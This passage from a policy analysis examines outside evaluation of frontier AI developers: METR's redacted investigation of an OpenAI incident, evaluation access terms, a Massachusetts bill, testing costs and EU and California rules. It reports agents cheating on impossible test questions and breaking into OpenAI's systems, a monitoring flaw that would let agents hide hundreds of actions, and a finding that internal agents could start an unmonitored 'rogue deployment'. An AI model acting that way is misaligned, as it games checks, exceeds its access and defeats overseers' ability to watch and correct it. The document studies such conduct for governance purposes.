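The limit on verbatim reasoning has a plausible commercial purpose, because a rival can use samples of one model's reasoning to train another, and thirty excerpts give it little to train on. METR chose which thirty to print, so OpenAI could not select only the least alarming ones. Paraphrasing the others was a reasonable compromise, though METR acknowledged that it was unsure what some passages meant.

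Some redactions matter less because readers have other evidence. The transcripts lost some activity whenever an agent's software environment was reset to an earlier state. One calculation suggested that 7.5% of the agents' running time was missing. METR judged that figure too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted, and estimated the loss at 3 to 4%. Readers can't check those reasons, but METR also described a procedure in which it took 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote them. It considered the result consistent with its estimate.

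The redacted information about training matters more, because judging whether OpenAI's next product could do this requires knowing why the research model did it. But the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so removing the redaction would have given only part of the explanation.

The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked them to add. They excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. METR listed these exclusions, so readers at least know which questions no independent party had examined.

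OpenAI commented on drafts of METR's report on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. In response, METR corrected errors and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. It published the report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's account, which METR had not seen beforehand.

METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement covers removals but not changes of emphasis. Two reports with the same facts could leave readers with different ideas of what went wrong if one opened with the break-in and the other with the impossible test questions that led agents to cheat.

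METR also admitted that it relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew the report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. Both considerations affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

The admission is to METR's credit, but it slightly weakens the statement about redactions, because the people who decided which removals mattered also wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders. METR took no fee, which would have been another source of pressure. It did use about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and those models did most of the analysis.

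So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access over its critical findings. It found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March and published an alarming assessment of four companies in May, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it deeper access later in the year. It is harder to know how the two companies would have responded to reports written without regard to their reaction.

### Four companies in one report

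The May assessment was METR's Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, such as how they used those models internally. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing.

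Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, wrote that METR also prepared a private report for each company. This division handles trade secrets fairly well. Each company can receive the details that concern it, while the public gets a conclusion that METR could not have reached without those details. METR stated the main conclusion about AI companies in general, so a rival learns little about how any one of them trains its models, but a customer or legislator also can't tell which company has the most serious problem.

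A company also has less power over a joint assessment. METR would have had no investigation if OpenAI had withdrawn its cooperation in August, but a joint exercise with four companies can continue with three, and readers will wonder why one is missing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another risk assessment that ran from August to October 2026, so companies' worries about secrecy did not end this kind of work after one report.

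Outside reviews of a company's own reports are another way to protect details. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer that has read the complete text can tell the public whether the missing passages change its opinion. STREAM recommends similar attestations for hazardous details.

### What the companies had agreed by December

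On 15 October, two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The article may not have caused the change, since one of Reuters' sources said the talks had shifted a week earlier.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, including customer data, privileged attorney-client communications, and details of model architecture. METR may publicly say what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

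CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it.

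METR therefore worked under three different sets of terms within a few months.

| METR's work | What the company could remove | What METR could tell readers about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Anything nonpublic | A description in wording agreed with OpenAI, and whether OpenAI removed anything else important |
| Review of OpenAI's agent monitoring | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
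| Risk assessments at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories | The kind of information, and whether METR agreed with its removal |

OpenAI had a better reason for secrecy in the monitoring review than in most cases, because agents and attackers could use a detailed account of how to escape monitoring, at least until OpenAI repaired the flaws. It said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The risk of misuse justifies withholding the method, but not preventing the evaluators from saying that something was missing, because nobody could exploit that statement.

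The terms also fit poorly with OpenAI's statement to Reuters, nine days before the summary appeared, that evaluators can disclose whether the company made major redactions. OpenAI probably agreed the terms before the pilot began in July, so they may not reflect its position in October. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September, in which six companies promised independent evaluation but did not say how it should work. OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and Mowshowitz read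 the omission as a possible retreat from it.

By December, Anthropic had chosen to give one evaluator, METR, terms close to those Amodei had promised. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of the company's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

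### Telling readers that a redaction matters

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators in all embedded assessments publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer would see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would then state whether any redaction was material to the report's conclusions.

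Suppose evaluators review the invented break-in test, in which the model solved 9 of 40 tasks and a score of 10 would have delayed its release. The developer redacts the token budget as a trade secret, but the evaluators know that the score was still rising when the budget ran out. They could write that the redacted figure matters because a moderately larger budget would probably have taken the model to 10. A regulator would then know what to ask for, and the budget would stay hidden from competitors.

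A developer with a real secret should welcome an independent statement that a redaction doesn't change the result, because it makes readers more likely to accept the redaction. A developer that refuses to allow the statement can't easily cite trade secrecy as the reason, since the statement need not contain the secret.

The statement is only useful if evaluators are free to make an unfavourable one. METR's terms at Anthropic explicitly allow this. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction, but it could warn readers in the summary at the top if they had failed to agree. Without that option, a company could reject every description that made a redaction look important.

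Whether a redaction is material also depends on the question. METR judged OpenAI's redactions against METR's own conclusions about the seven agreed questions. Details of the main model's training might be unimportant to an account of what the agents did in July but essential to a government deciding whether to allow a successor. A useful statement about materiality would therefore name the conclusion it refers to. A separate statement for each redaction would also be better than a single verdict on the whole report, because one serious omission is easy to miss among twenty harmless ones.

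None of this deals with changes of emphasis. The developer could publish its objections as a signed reply, so that evaluators need only correct factual errors. Evaluators could also give their draft from before the developer commented to a trusted outside body, which could compare it with the published version in a dispute.

### Permission to publish

Readers can see that a report has been redacted, but when a company refuses permission to publish, they may not learn that the review took place.

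Letting companies veto publication can distort the public's view of a whole industry. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and find serious problems in four, but the companies block three of those four. The public sees seven reports, of which one, or about 14%, describes a serious problem, when the true rate was 40%. Readers would be badly misled even if every published report were accurate and complete. A company that never used its veto would suffer too, because readers could not distinguish its good results from those of a company that had suppressed the bad ones.

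Anthropic says it must approve reports by new evaluators because they are still learning how its models work and building a relationship with the company. New evaluators do make mistakes, and might publish a secret without recognising it, but the rights to comment and to redact address those problems. Requiring approval also lets Anthropic stop a report that is correct and contains no secrets, and inexperience can't justify that power.

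SecureBio's place at the lowest level is harder to explain, because it has published results for OpenAI's models. Its rule against redactions that hide unfavourable findings would have little effect if a developer could refuse permission for the whole report. Anthropic may never refuse, and a narrow review may reveal less than an embedded one. If so, Anthropic would lose little by giving up the right to refuse.

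The confidentiality clause that Reuters saw is less severe on paper because it applies only to confidential information, not to the whole report. Its effect depends on the definition of "confidential". If the term covers anything the evaluator learned on the job, the company can remove every finding. A closed list of confidential categories, like the one in METR's agreement with Anthropic, prevents this because a bad result does not count as customer data or model architecture just because it is embarrassing.

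Contracts could also limit delay, which matters more here than in most publishing disputes because a report held back for seven weeks may describe a model that a newer one has already replaced. A developer might have ten business days to mark passages that fall within the list, after which the evaluator could publish. The evaluator would always have the right to state that a review took place, what it covered, and whether the developer refused consent to anything.

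If a company still blocks publication of an important finding, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to its board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would add a government body for cases where other mechanisms have failed. A regulator could then act on a secret finding without exposing the company's methods to its rivals. Customers, and other developers with the same monitoring flaw, would learn of the finding only if the regulator told them.

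## Cost, scarce auditors and the Massachusetts bill of 2026

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted for a bill that would set by law some of the terms that evaluators and developers had been negotiating in private. Under the bill, outside evaluators would publish their own reports, and developers could remove passages only for listed reasons. Opponents talked more about cost, delay and a shortage of qualified people than about secrecy.

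### What the two versions would require

The AI rules are one chapter of an economic development bill that also covers housing, electric scooters and happy hours. The joint committee's version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5527*, dates from June. Senators then strengthened their own draft on the floor with Amendment 471, published as *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

Under both versions, a "large frontier developer" would publish a risk report on the models it has released and on any internal models that are materially more capable. The report would assess each type of catastrophic risk, which the June text defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Senate wants the report to contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion.

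The developer would also hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its published safety framework and the disclosure rules. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following that framework.

For the independent evaluation, evaluators would get the developer's most capable models and the unredacted documents, and would assess each type of risk themselves. They would also state whether they disagreed with the risk report and whether its redactions mattered, as Charnock and colleagues had recommended for embedded assessments.

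| | Joint committee, June | Senate, July |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report | At least every 180 days | At least every 180 days, with a comparison to the previous one |
| Compliance audit | Yearly, from July 2027 at the earliest | Yearly, from January 2027 at the earliest |
| Independent evaluation | Within 30 days of each risk report, and at least every 180 days | Within 30 days of each risk report, and at least every 120 days |
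| Grace period for a developer that becomes "large" | 90 days | 180 days |

Neither version of the bill contains a fixed protocol. Evaluators would choose their own tests and describe their methods afterwards, and the risk report has broad headings instead of a detailed list of questions. The objections are therefore mostly to outside checking, not to planning.

The Senate's intervals are also poorly matched. If a developer publishes risk reports on day 0 and day 180 and has an evaluation within 30 days of each, the evaluations are at least 150 days apart, so the 120-day limit requires another between them. Read that way, the text requires about four evaluations a year. The developer could cut this to three by publishing a risk report every 120 days. The June version used 180 days for both intervals and so required about two.

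### Where the bill stands

The Senate passed its version of the bill on 24 July (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). The House rejected that text on 30 July, and each chamber appointed three members to a conference committee to write a compromise.

Four months later the conference committee had not produced a compromise bill. Under new rules, conference committees can keep working after formal sessions end in July, but NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported in mid-November that negotiators felt no real urgency. On 30 November, 13 bills remained in conference, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 5 January 2027 dies.

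At the start of December 2026, nobody was required to follow any of these rules. Governor Maura Healey would also have to sign the bill. She had left the AI safeguards out of her original proposal, and in September she called for federal regulation, as NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reported.

### Small firms and the revenue threshold

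The trade associations CCIA and SIIA wrote to the joint committee on 1 July, before the Senate shortened the evaluation interval. They warned of burdens on companies, particularly "small businesses and startups who can afford such burdens the least".

Their own letter says the audit rule applies to a "large frontier developer". BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, summarises the October 2025 version of the bill as covering companies with annual revenues over $500 million. Under the June text, the attorney general would review the definition every year so that it keeps applying to "well-resourced frontier developers".

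Smaller frontier developers would have lighter duties under the June text. When they released a model, they would have to publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They would not have to hire an auditor or evaluator. None of these duties would apply to a startup that builds an app on another company's model, because it is not developing a frontier model.

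The trade bodies could argue that large developers would pass the cost on to small customers. That is possible, but customers would notice only if the cost were large compared with the developers' revenue. The trade bodies could also argue that a growing company would face all the duties at once when it reached the threshold. The Senate doubled the grace period to 180 days, which answers some of that concern, and lawmakers could phase in the evaluations if that isn't enough.

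Opponents of the federal proposals have made a similar argument. The Great American AI Act, a June draft in Congress, would have applied its audits to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and few entrepreneurs run companies of that size. NetChoice still said the audits could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets" at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

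### Whether there are enough qualified people

The trade bodies had a better argument about auditors. They wrote that no credible or standardised system exists for the audits in the bill, and that companies would have to comply before the state had any standards or qualified evaluators. They wanted Massachusetts to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. Virginia told a state agency to examine whether objective measures exist, what standards an auditor could apply, and whether the state could license and oversee auditors.

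The complaint concerns two kinds of work. A compliance auditor checks a company's records against its promises, and the bill allows the auditor to contract with technical specialists. An established audit firm could learn to do this, though there is no agreed standard for frontier models. An independent evaluator has to find out what a model can do, which requires people who understand biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI systems escape control.

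METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research have all done outside evaluations for developers, and in September six companies promised independent evaluation in the White House accord. A developer that has accepted outside evaluation can hardly claim that nobody is competent to do it. It can still say that there are too few evaluators, and the testers who told Axios in July that they could not keep up would probably agree.

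As a rough estimate, if the law covers ten developers and each evaluation takes six specialists six weeks, two evaluations a year per developer, as in the June text, would take 720 weeks of work, or about 16 people working full time. Four a year would take about 32 people. These are small numbers for an industry this rich, but METR's whole team inside Anthropic has six people. The specialists are also attractive recruits for the developers they would evaluate. The June text would bar them from joining a developer for a year after the report on it appears, which protects their independence but may discourage some from becoming evaluators.

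The bill includes a plan to increase the supply of evaluators. The attorney general would publish standards for them, explore licensing them, and help new evaluation groups with money and other resources. The trade bodies' letter doesn't mention this plan. The plan mentions evaluators but not compliance auditors, so it would leave part of the trade bodies' complaint unanswered, and the public funding depends on lawmakers appropriating it.

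The timing is a more serious problem. The Senate gave the attorney general a year from the act's effective date to develop the plan. The evaluation duty would begin in January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Even if today's largest developers were treated as first qualifying on the day the act took effect, their first evaluation would be due within about 300 days, two months before the deadline for the standards. The trade bodies are right that the state would require evaluations before deciding who is qualified to do them.

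The remedy is to make the first evaluation due after the attorney general publishes the standards, for example six months later. The trade bodies asked instead for a feasibility study before any mandatory audit. A study could easily take a year, and there would be no deadline for audits to become mandatory afterward. Pilot evaluations by existing groups would probably answer the same questions faster, since people would learn which standards they need by trying to evaluate models.

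California has taken another approach, a new registry of AI auditors. Companies can use it to see whom they can hire, and the state can attach conditions to it, which is part of what the trade bodies said was missing. But the registry does not train anyone, and being listed is little evidence that an auditor could judge a test of biological risk.

A new California law may also increase demand for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, published by Boston 25 News. Those audits need different expertise from tests of hacking ability. They could compete with frontier audits for general auditing staff, but regular paid work also persuades firms to train more people.

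The Senate's text requires evaluators to be financially independent of the developer, yet it allows the developer to pay them market rates if no other funding exists. A small group that does four paid evaluations a year for one company would depend on that company in the ordinary sense. The ban on tying payment to results doesn't solve this, because the developer can still choose a different evaluator next time. Pooled funding, which the bill mentions as a possibility, would be a better solution if anyone contributed to it.

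### OpenAI's preference for the Illinois law

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, which legislators passed in May. The law requires an annual outside audit, mainly to check that developers follow their own safety guidelines and make the required disclosures.

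Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

The comparison is fair about the depth of the work but less fair about the disruption, because evaluators would work on a copy of the model while customers kept using it. A superficial inspection is also little comfort if the worry is a catastrophic failure that it wouldn't detect. The Illinois audit measures a company against guidelines that the company writes and can rewrite, as OpenAI was doing in the same month.

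OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers fear. Neither Massachusetts text requires a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The evaluations happen on a set schedule, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. A developer might choose to delay a launch to avoid an embarrassing finding, and its staff would have to spend time answering evaluators' questions. These burdens are real, but they are much smaller than a compulsory wait. OpenAI has restricted its strongest cyber abilities to selected users, so it accepts that some useful models should be released slowly.

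Its complaint about inconsistent rules is stronger, though "confusion" overstates the problem. Massachusetts would require a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois, plus evaluations that Illinois doesn't require. A company could obey both laws, but the two states might require duplicate audits, with different start dates and different forms for the same facts.

The June text already lets the attorney general prevent duplicate incident reporting by designating a federal law that is at least as strict. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. Lawmakers could extend this to audits and evaluations, and could accept a report written for another state. OpenAI would prefer that the Illinois standard be adopted everywhere, which would remove the evaluations as well as the duplication.

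OpenAI supported the audits in the federal FRONTIER Act in September, which narrows its objection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. According to CBS News, it would require an independent organisation to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The organisation would have to judge the quality of the protocols, which goes well beyond checking that the company followed them. The bill would also require developers to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents.

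OpenAI can support a strict federal audit and oppose a strict state one without contradicting itself, since a single national rule avoids duplication. But it can't easily cite the shortage of auditors against the Massachusetts bill, because a federal audit would need the same people. Nor can it object in principle to outsiders judging the substance of its safety work. That leaves it objecting only to how often the evaluations take place and to each state writing its own rules.

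The strength of that objection depends on whether a national rule is likely. The June draft by the same two sponsors would have blocked state regulation of model development for three years, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called such a block a "non-starter". In November the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026) expected the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety laws but thought divided government made their scope and timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) thought states might move faster than Congress. If they are right, a state that waits for a uniform standard may wait a long time.

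### Anthropic's support for the stricter rule

Developers disagreed about the bill. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over the evaluations every four months. Anthropic has argued that states should adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard, and it called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan.

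Frequent evaluations have advantages over annual audits. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so a company could release and replace several models between audits. Evaluations every 120 days would still miss some models, but far fewer. The evaluators would also assess the risk directly, so a developer could not do well simply by promising little.

Anthropic might also gain commercially. It already publishes risk reports, a term the bill also uses, and METR has been working inside the company since October. A rival without those arrangements would have to build them, so the law would cost it more than it would cost Anthropic. A law that binds everyone also protects a cautious company from losing its lead to a less cautious one. Anthropic could benefit in these ways and still believe that the law is good for the public.

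However, some parts of the bill would constrain Anthropic more than its current practice does. Evaluators would publish without the approval that Anthropic requires for SecureBio's reports, and the evaluations would happen whether or not Anthropic's policy called for outside review. This makes Anthropic's support for the bill more credible than if the bill merely copied that practice.

OpenAI's position is convenient too, because the Illinois audit would require less of the company. The two companies' interests don't determine whether 120 days is the right interval. A legislator would learn more by asking how much the extra evaluations cost and what they are likely to find.

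### What the testing costs

The cost of testing a model is the number of tasks, multiplied by the number of attempts at each and the cost of an attempt. The invented break-in test has 40 tasks with three attempts at each, so at an assumed $50 an attempt, one full run costs $6,000. The testers ran it three times because of the repair and the compaction feature, which cost $18,000 in total. Amendments are therefore cheap for a test of this size, but they might not be for a larger one.

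Large tests can cost far more. The research institute Epoch AI has reported mathematics runs that cost over $220,000. Strong models use a great many tokens on hard problems, so a long cyber test with a generous token budget could also be expensive.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the performance that cost $220,000 would cost between $22,000 and $44,000 a year later. Testers of frontier models benefit little because they have to test the newest model, which is often larger and reasons at greater length. The saving is more useful for rerunning an older test on an older model, as METR did when it revised its time horizons.

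A developer that paid for three $220,000 runs a year, one for each 120-day period, would spend $660,000. That is about 0.13% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest the bill would cover, and about 0.001% for one that takes in $50 billion.

That calculation leaves out most of the work. Staff have to build the harness, improve the elicitation and read the transcripts, and some questions need human trials such as uplift studies. Published prices for human trials are hard to find, and evaluators usually report staff time as a number of people or weeks, if at all. METR did value the model credits for its Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000.

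The following budget is hypothetical, except for the price of a model run. The testers' time comes from STREAM's imaginary evaluation, and each staff member costs an assumed $500,000 a year.

| Yearly item | Assumption | Cost | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs | Three runs at $220,000 | $660,000 | 0.13% |
| Testers' time | Three rounds, each with six researchers for eight weeks | $1.4 million | 0.28% |
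| One human trial | 100 participants for 40 hours each at $100 an hour | $400,000 | 0.08% |
| Writing and legal review | Three reports, each with four people for two weeks | $230,000 | 0.05% |
| Total | | $2.7 million | 0.54% |

In this example, people cost more than computing, as they probably would in most careful evaluations. The budget omits laboratory space, the annual audit, the company staff who answer questions, and separate tests for each type of risk. A realistic total could be several times higher. If it were ten times higher, a company at the threshold would spend 5.4% of its revenue on testing, which would be a serious burden, especially if the company is losing money. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend about 0.05%.

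The cost objection is strongest for companies just above the threshold. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, require fewer evaluations from companies near it, or let several developers share the cost of building a test. The Senate's text already lets a developer divide the work among several specialist evaluators, so no single evaluator has to hire experts in every field.

Some of this spending would happen without the bill. Developers already run dangerous-capability evaluations before major releases, and several pay or host outside testers. The bill's additional cost is the difference between what developers spend on this now and what four evaluations a year would cost. Nobody in the Massachusetts dispute seems to have published an estimate of that difference, even though cost was among the main objections.

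### What the report costs

Reporting, the last staff-time row in the table, accounts for less than a tenth of the total cost. Even if it doubled, it would be a small part of the budget. Most of what a standard report contains, such as the number of tasks, the harness, the token limit and the score, is known by the end of the test, and a few sentences are enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria.

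The June text would reduce the work further. A developer could satisfy the per-model disclosure rules by putting the required information in its ordinary model report. The six-monthly risk report would take more effort, because the developer would have to explain its reasoning well enough for an outsider to follow, and lawyers would have to review each redaction. But the second edition should be much easier than the first, since much of the description of threats and safeguards would carry over.

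Cost can therefore justify fewer evaluations, smaller human trials or a higher revenue threshold, but it gives a developer little reason to omit the margin of error from a test it has already paid for. It is also a weak objection to a fixed protocol, because the testers have to choose their tasks and scoring at some point anyway.

Delay could cost more than either the testing or the report. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so two days' lost revenue would equal the whole invented budget. A late launch would not stop all of a company's revenue, but it could let a rival win customers who never come back. Under the Massachusetts bill, a developer would bear that cost only if it chose to delay a launch until an evaluation was finished.

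## Reports owed to governments in Europe, California and Washington

The Massachusetts bill would make developers publish their risk reports and explain what they removed. A government can also collect the full report privately, which ought to suit a developer mainly worried about its rivals. The European Union collects test reports this way. California collects a few documents privately and otherwise lets developers publish with redactions. The White House has kept even its rules for reviewing models private.

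### The European model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, because those models could cause harm on a large scale. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a signatory must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the day a model goes on the market, the AI Office should have a report containing:

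- a general account of the model's architecture, training method and data
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail
- all the test results that matter for judging the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human scores
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
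- the access and resources that the developer's own testers and outside evaluators had
- any available reports by outside evaluators
- the safeguards and their limits
- the techniques the developer expects to use on the model over the next six months

Reed and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had stated concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion. A signatory must now give the AI Office such conditions and update the report if one of them is met. It must also send a new version at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and log the date and reason for each change.

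Random samples stop a developer from choosing the examples that make its test look best, but they also put hazardous information into a government's files. Five questions from a 33-question test on biological weapons, like Anthropic's, would be 15% of the test, and the report would include the model's answers. A signatory can't black these out, because the code allows redactions in this report only where national security laws that apply to the developer require them. An American developer might have to use that exception for some nuclear tests. Developers send everything else through a public link or a secure channel that the AI Office chooses.

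Developers may also have to disclose commercial secrets in the report. If a developer has made discoveries that change the risks, it should tell the AI Office about them. The code's examples include architectures that use computing power much more efficiently and new ways of scaling up models, which would be very valuable to competitors. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to keep such information confidential.

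The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of its report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The code sets no deadline for the summary. A developer could comply fully and still give its customers little more information than the thin model reports of 2025 did.

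A developer may also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Google took about that long to publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, including its argument that the risks are acceptable. This is sensible, because the company must have decided that the risks were acceptable before launch, and only the paperwork can wait. But a model typically spends 35 business days in the lead, so the AI Office might not read about the tests until 43% of that time has passed.

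### When Europe requires outside evaluators

A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions. One covers a new model that is about as safe as one already accepted, meaning that it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains) and creates no new kind of danger. A model that sets benchmark records would rarely qualify for this exception.

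The developer can also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. So a shortage of evaluators, the trade bodies' best argument in Massachusetts, doesn't block a launch in Europe. A developer could exploit the exception by offering terms no evaluator would accept and reporting that it found nobody. Since the model report has to justify the exception, the AI Office could ask to see the terms.

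Evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it, and the developer may not store or analyse their test questions and results without permission. The second rule protects the evaluators' secrets, which developers seldom mention in their complaints. A company that kept SecureBio's private questions could train on them, even by accident, and ruin the test.

The code contains very little that amounts to a fixed protocol. A signatory writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and must finalize it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The testers will usually know most of the scores by then. The developer could still revise a risk level to suit the scores, although it would have to log and explain the change.

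### Who signed, and what the others objected to

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list.

Kent Walker complained about "requirements that expose trade secrets" in late July 2025, after the final code was public, so the offer of a private filing had not completely satisfied Google. But he was criticizing European requirements more broadly, and these also oblige every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a detailed summary of the content used to train it. That summary gives rivals commercial information even if the safety tests go to the AI Office privately. Google still signed the code.

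Meta's reasons were different. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Filing reports privately would not resolve a complaint that the duties are too broad. Meta had shown by 2026 that it could let outsiders see sensitive material, by taking part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. But that project was voluntary, and a company may reasonably be more wary of a regulator that can fine it.

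xAI's choice is the most informative of the three. In a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety", and it criticized the rest of the code, particularly the copyright rules. The chapter it accepted is the one with the model report, the random samples and the outside evaluators. If handing test results to a regulator had been xAI's main worry, it would have rejected that chapter first.

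A company may sign the code of practice without being happy with it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show in some other way that it does so. Some companies probably signed with these consequences in mind.

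### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year the AI Office could do little to a company that sent it a poor report. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explained. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

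The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the EU, described the office's approach before that date as very cooperative. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and asked companies that had not published their training summaries about copyright and training data.

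The Commission did not name the recipients, so readers can't find out whether the AI Office asked a particular developer about its outside evaluations, let alone whether the developer satisfied it.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself. A 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers how it may do so, including by accessing source code and using independent experts. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions of access. Such an inspection would expose far more of a company's methods than the model report does, so a developer with valuable secrets has good reason to submit a complete report.

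The Commission also has stronger powers. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### What California lets developers remove

California relies more on publication. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, much like amending a protocol. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may include these summaries in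 an ordinary model report.

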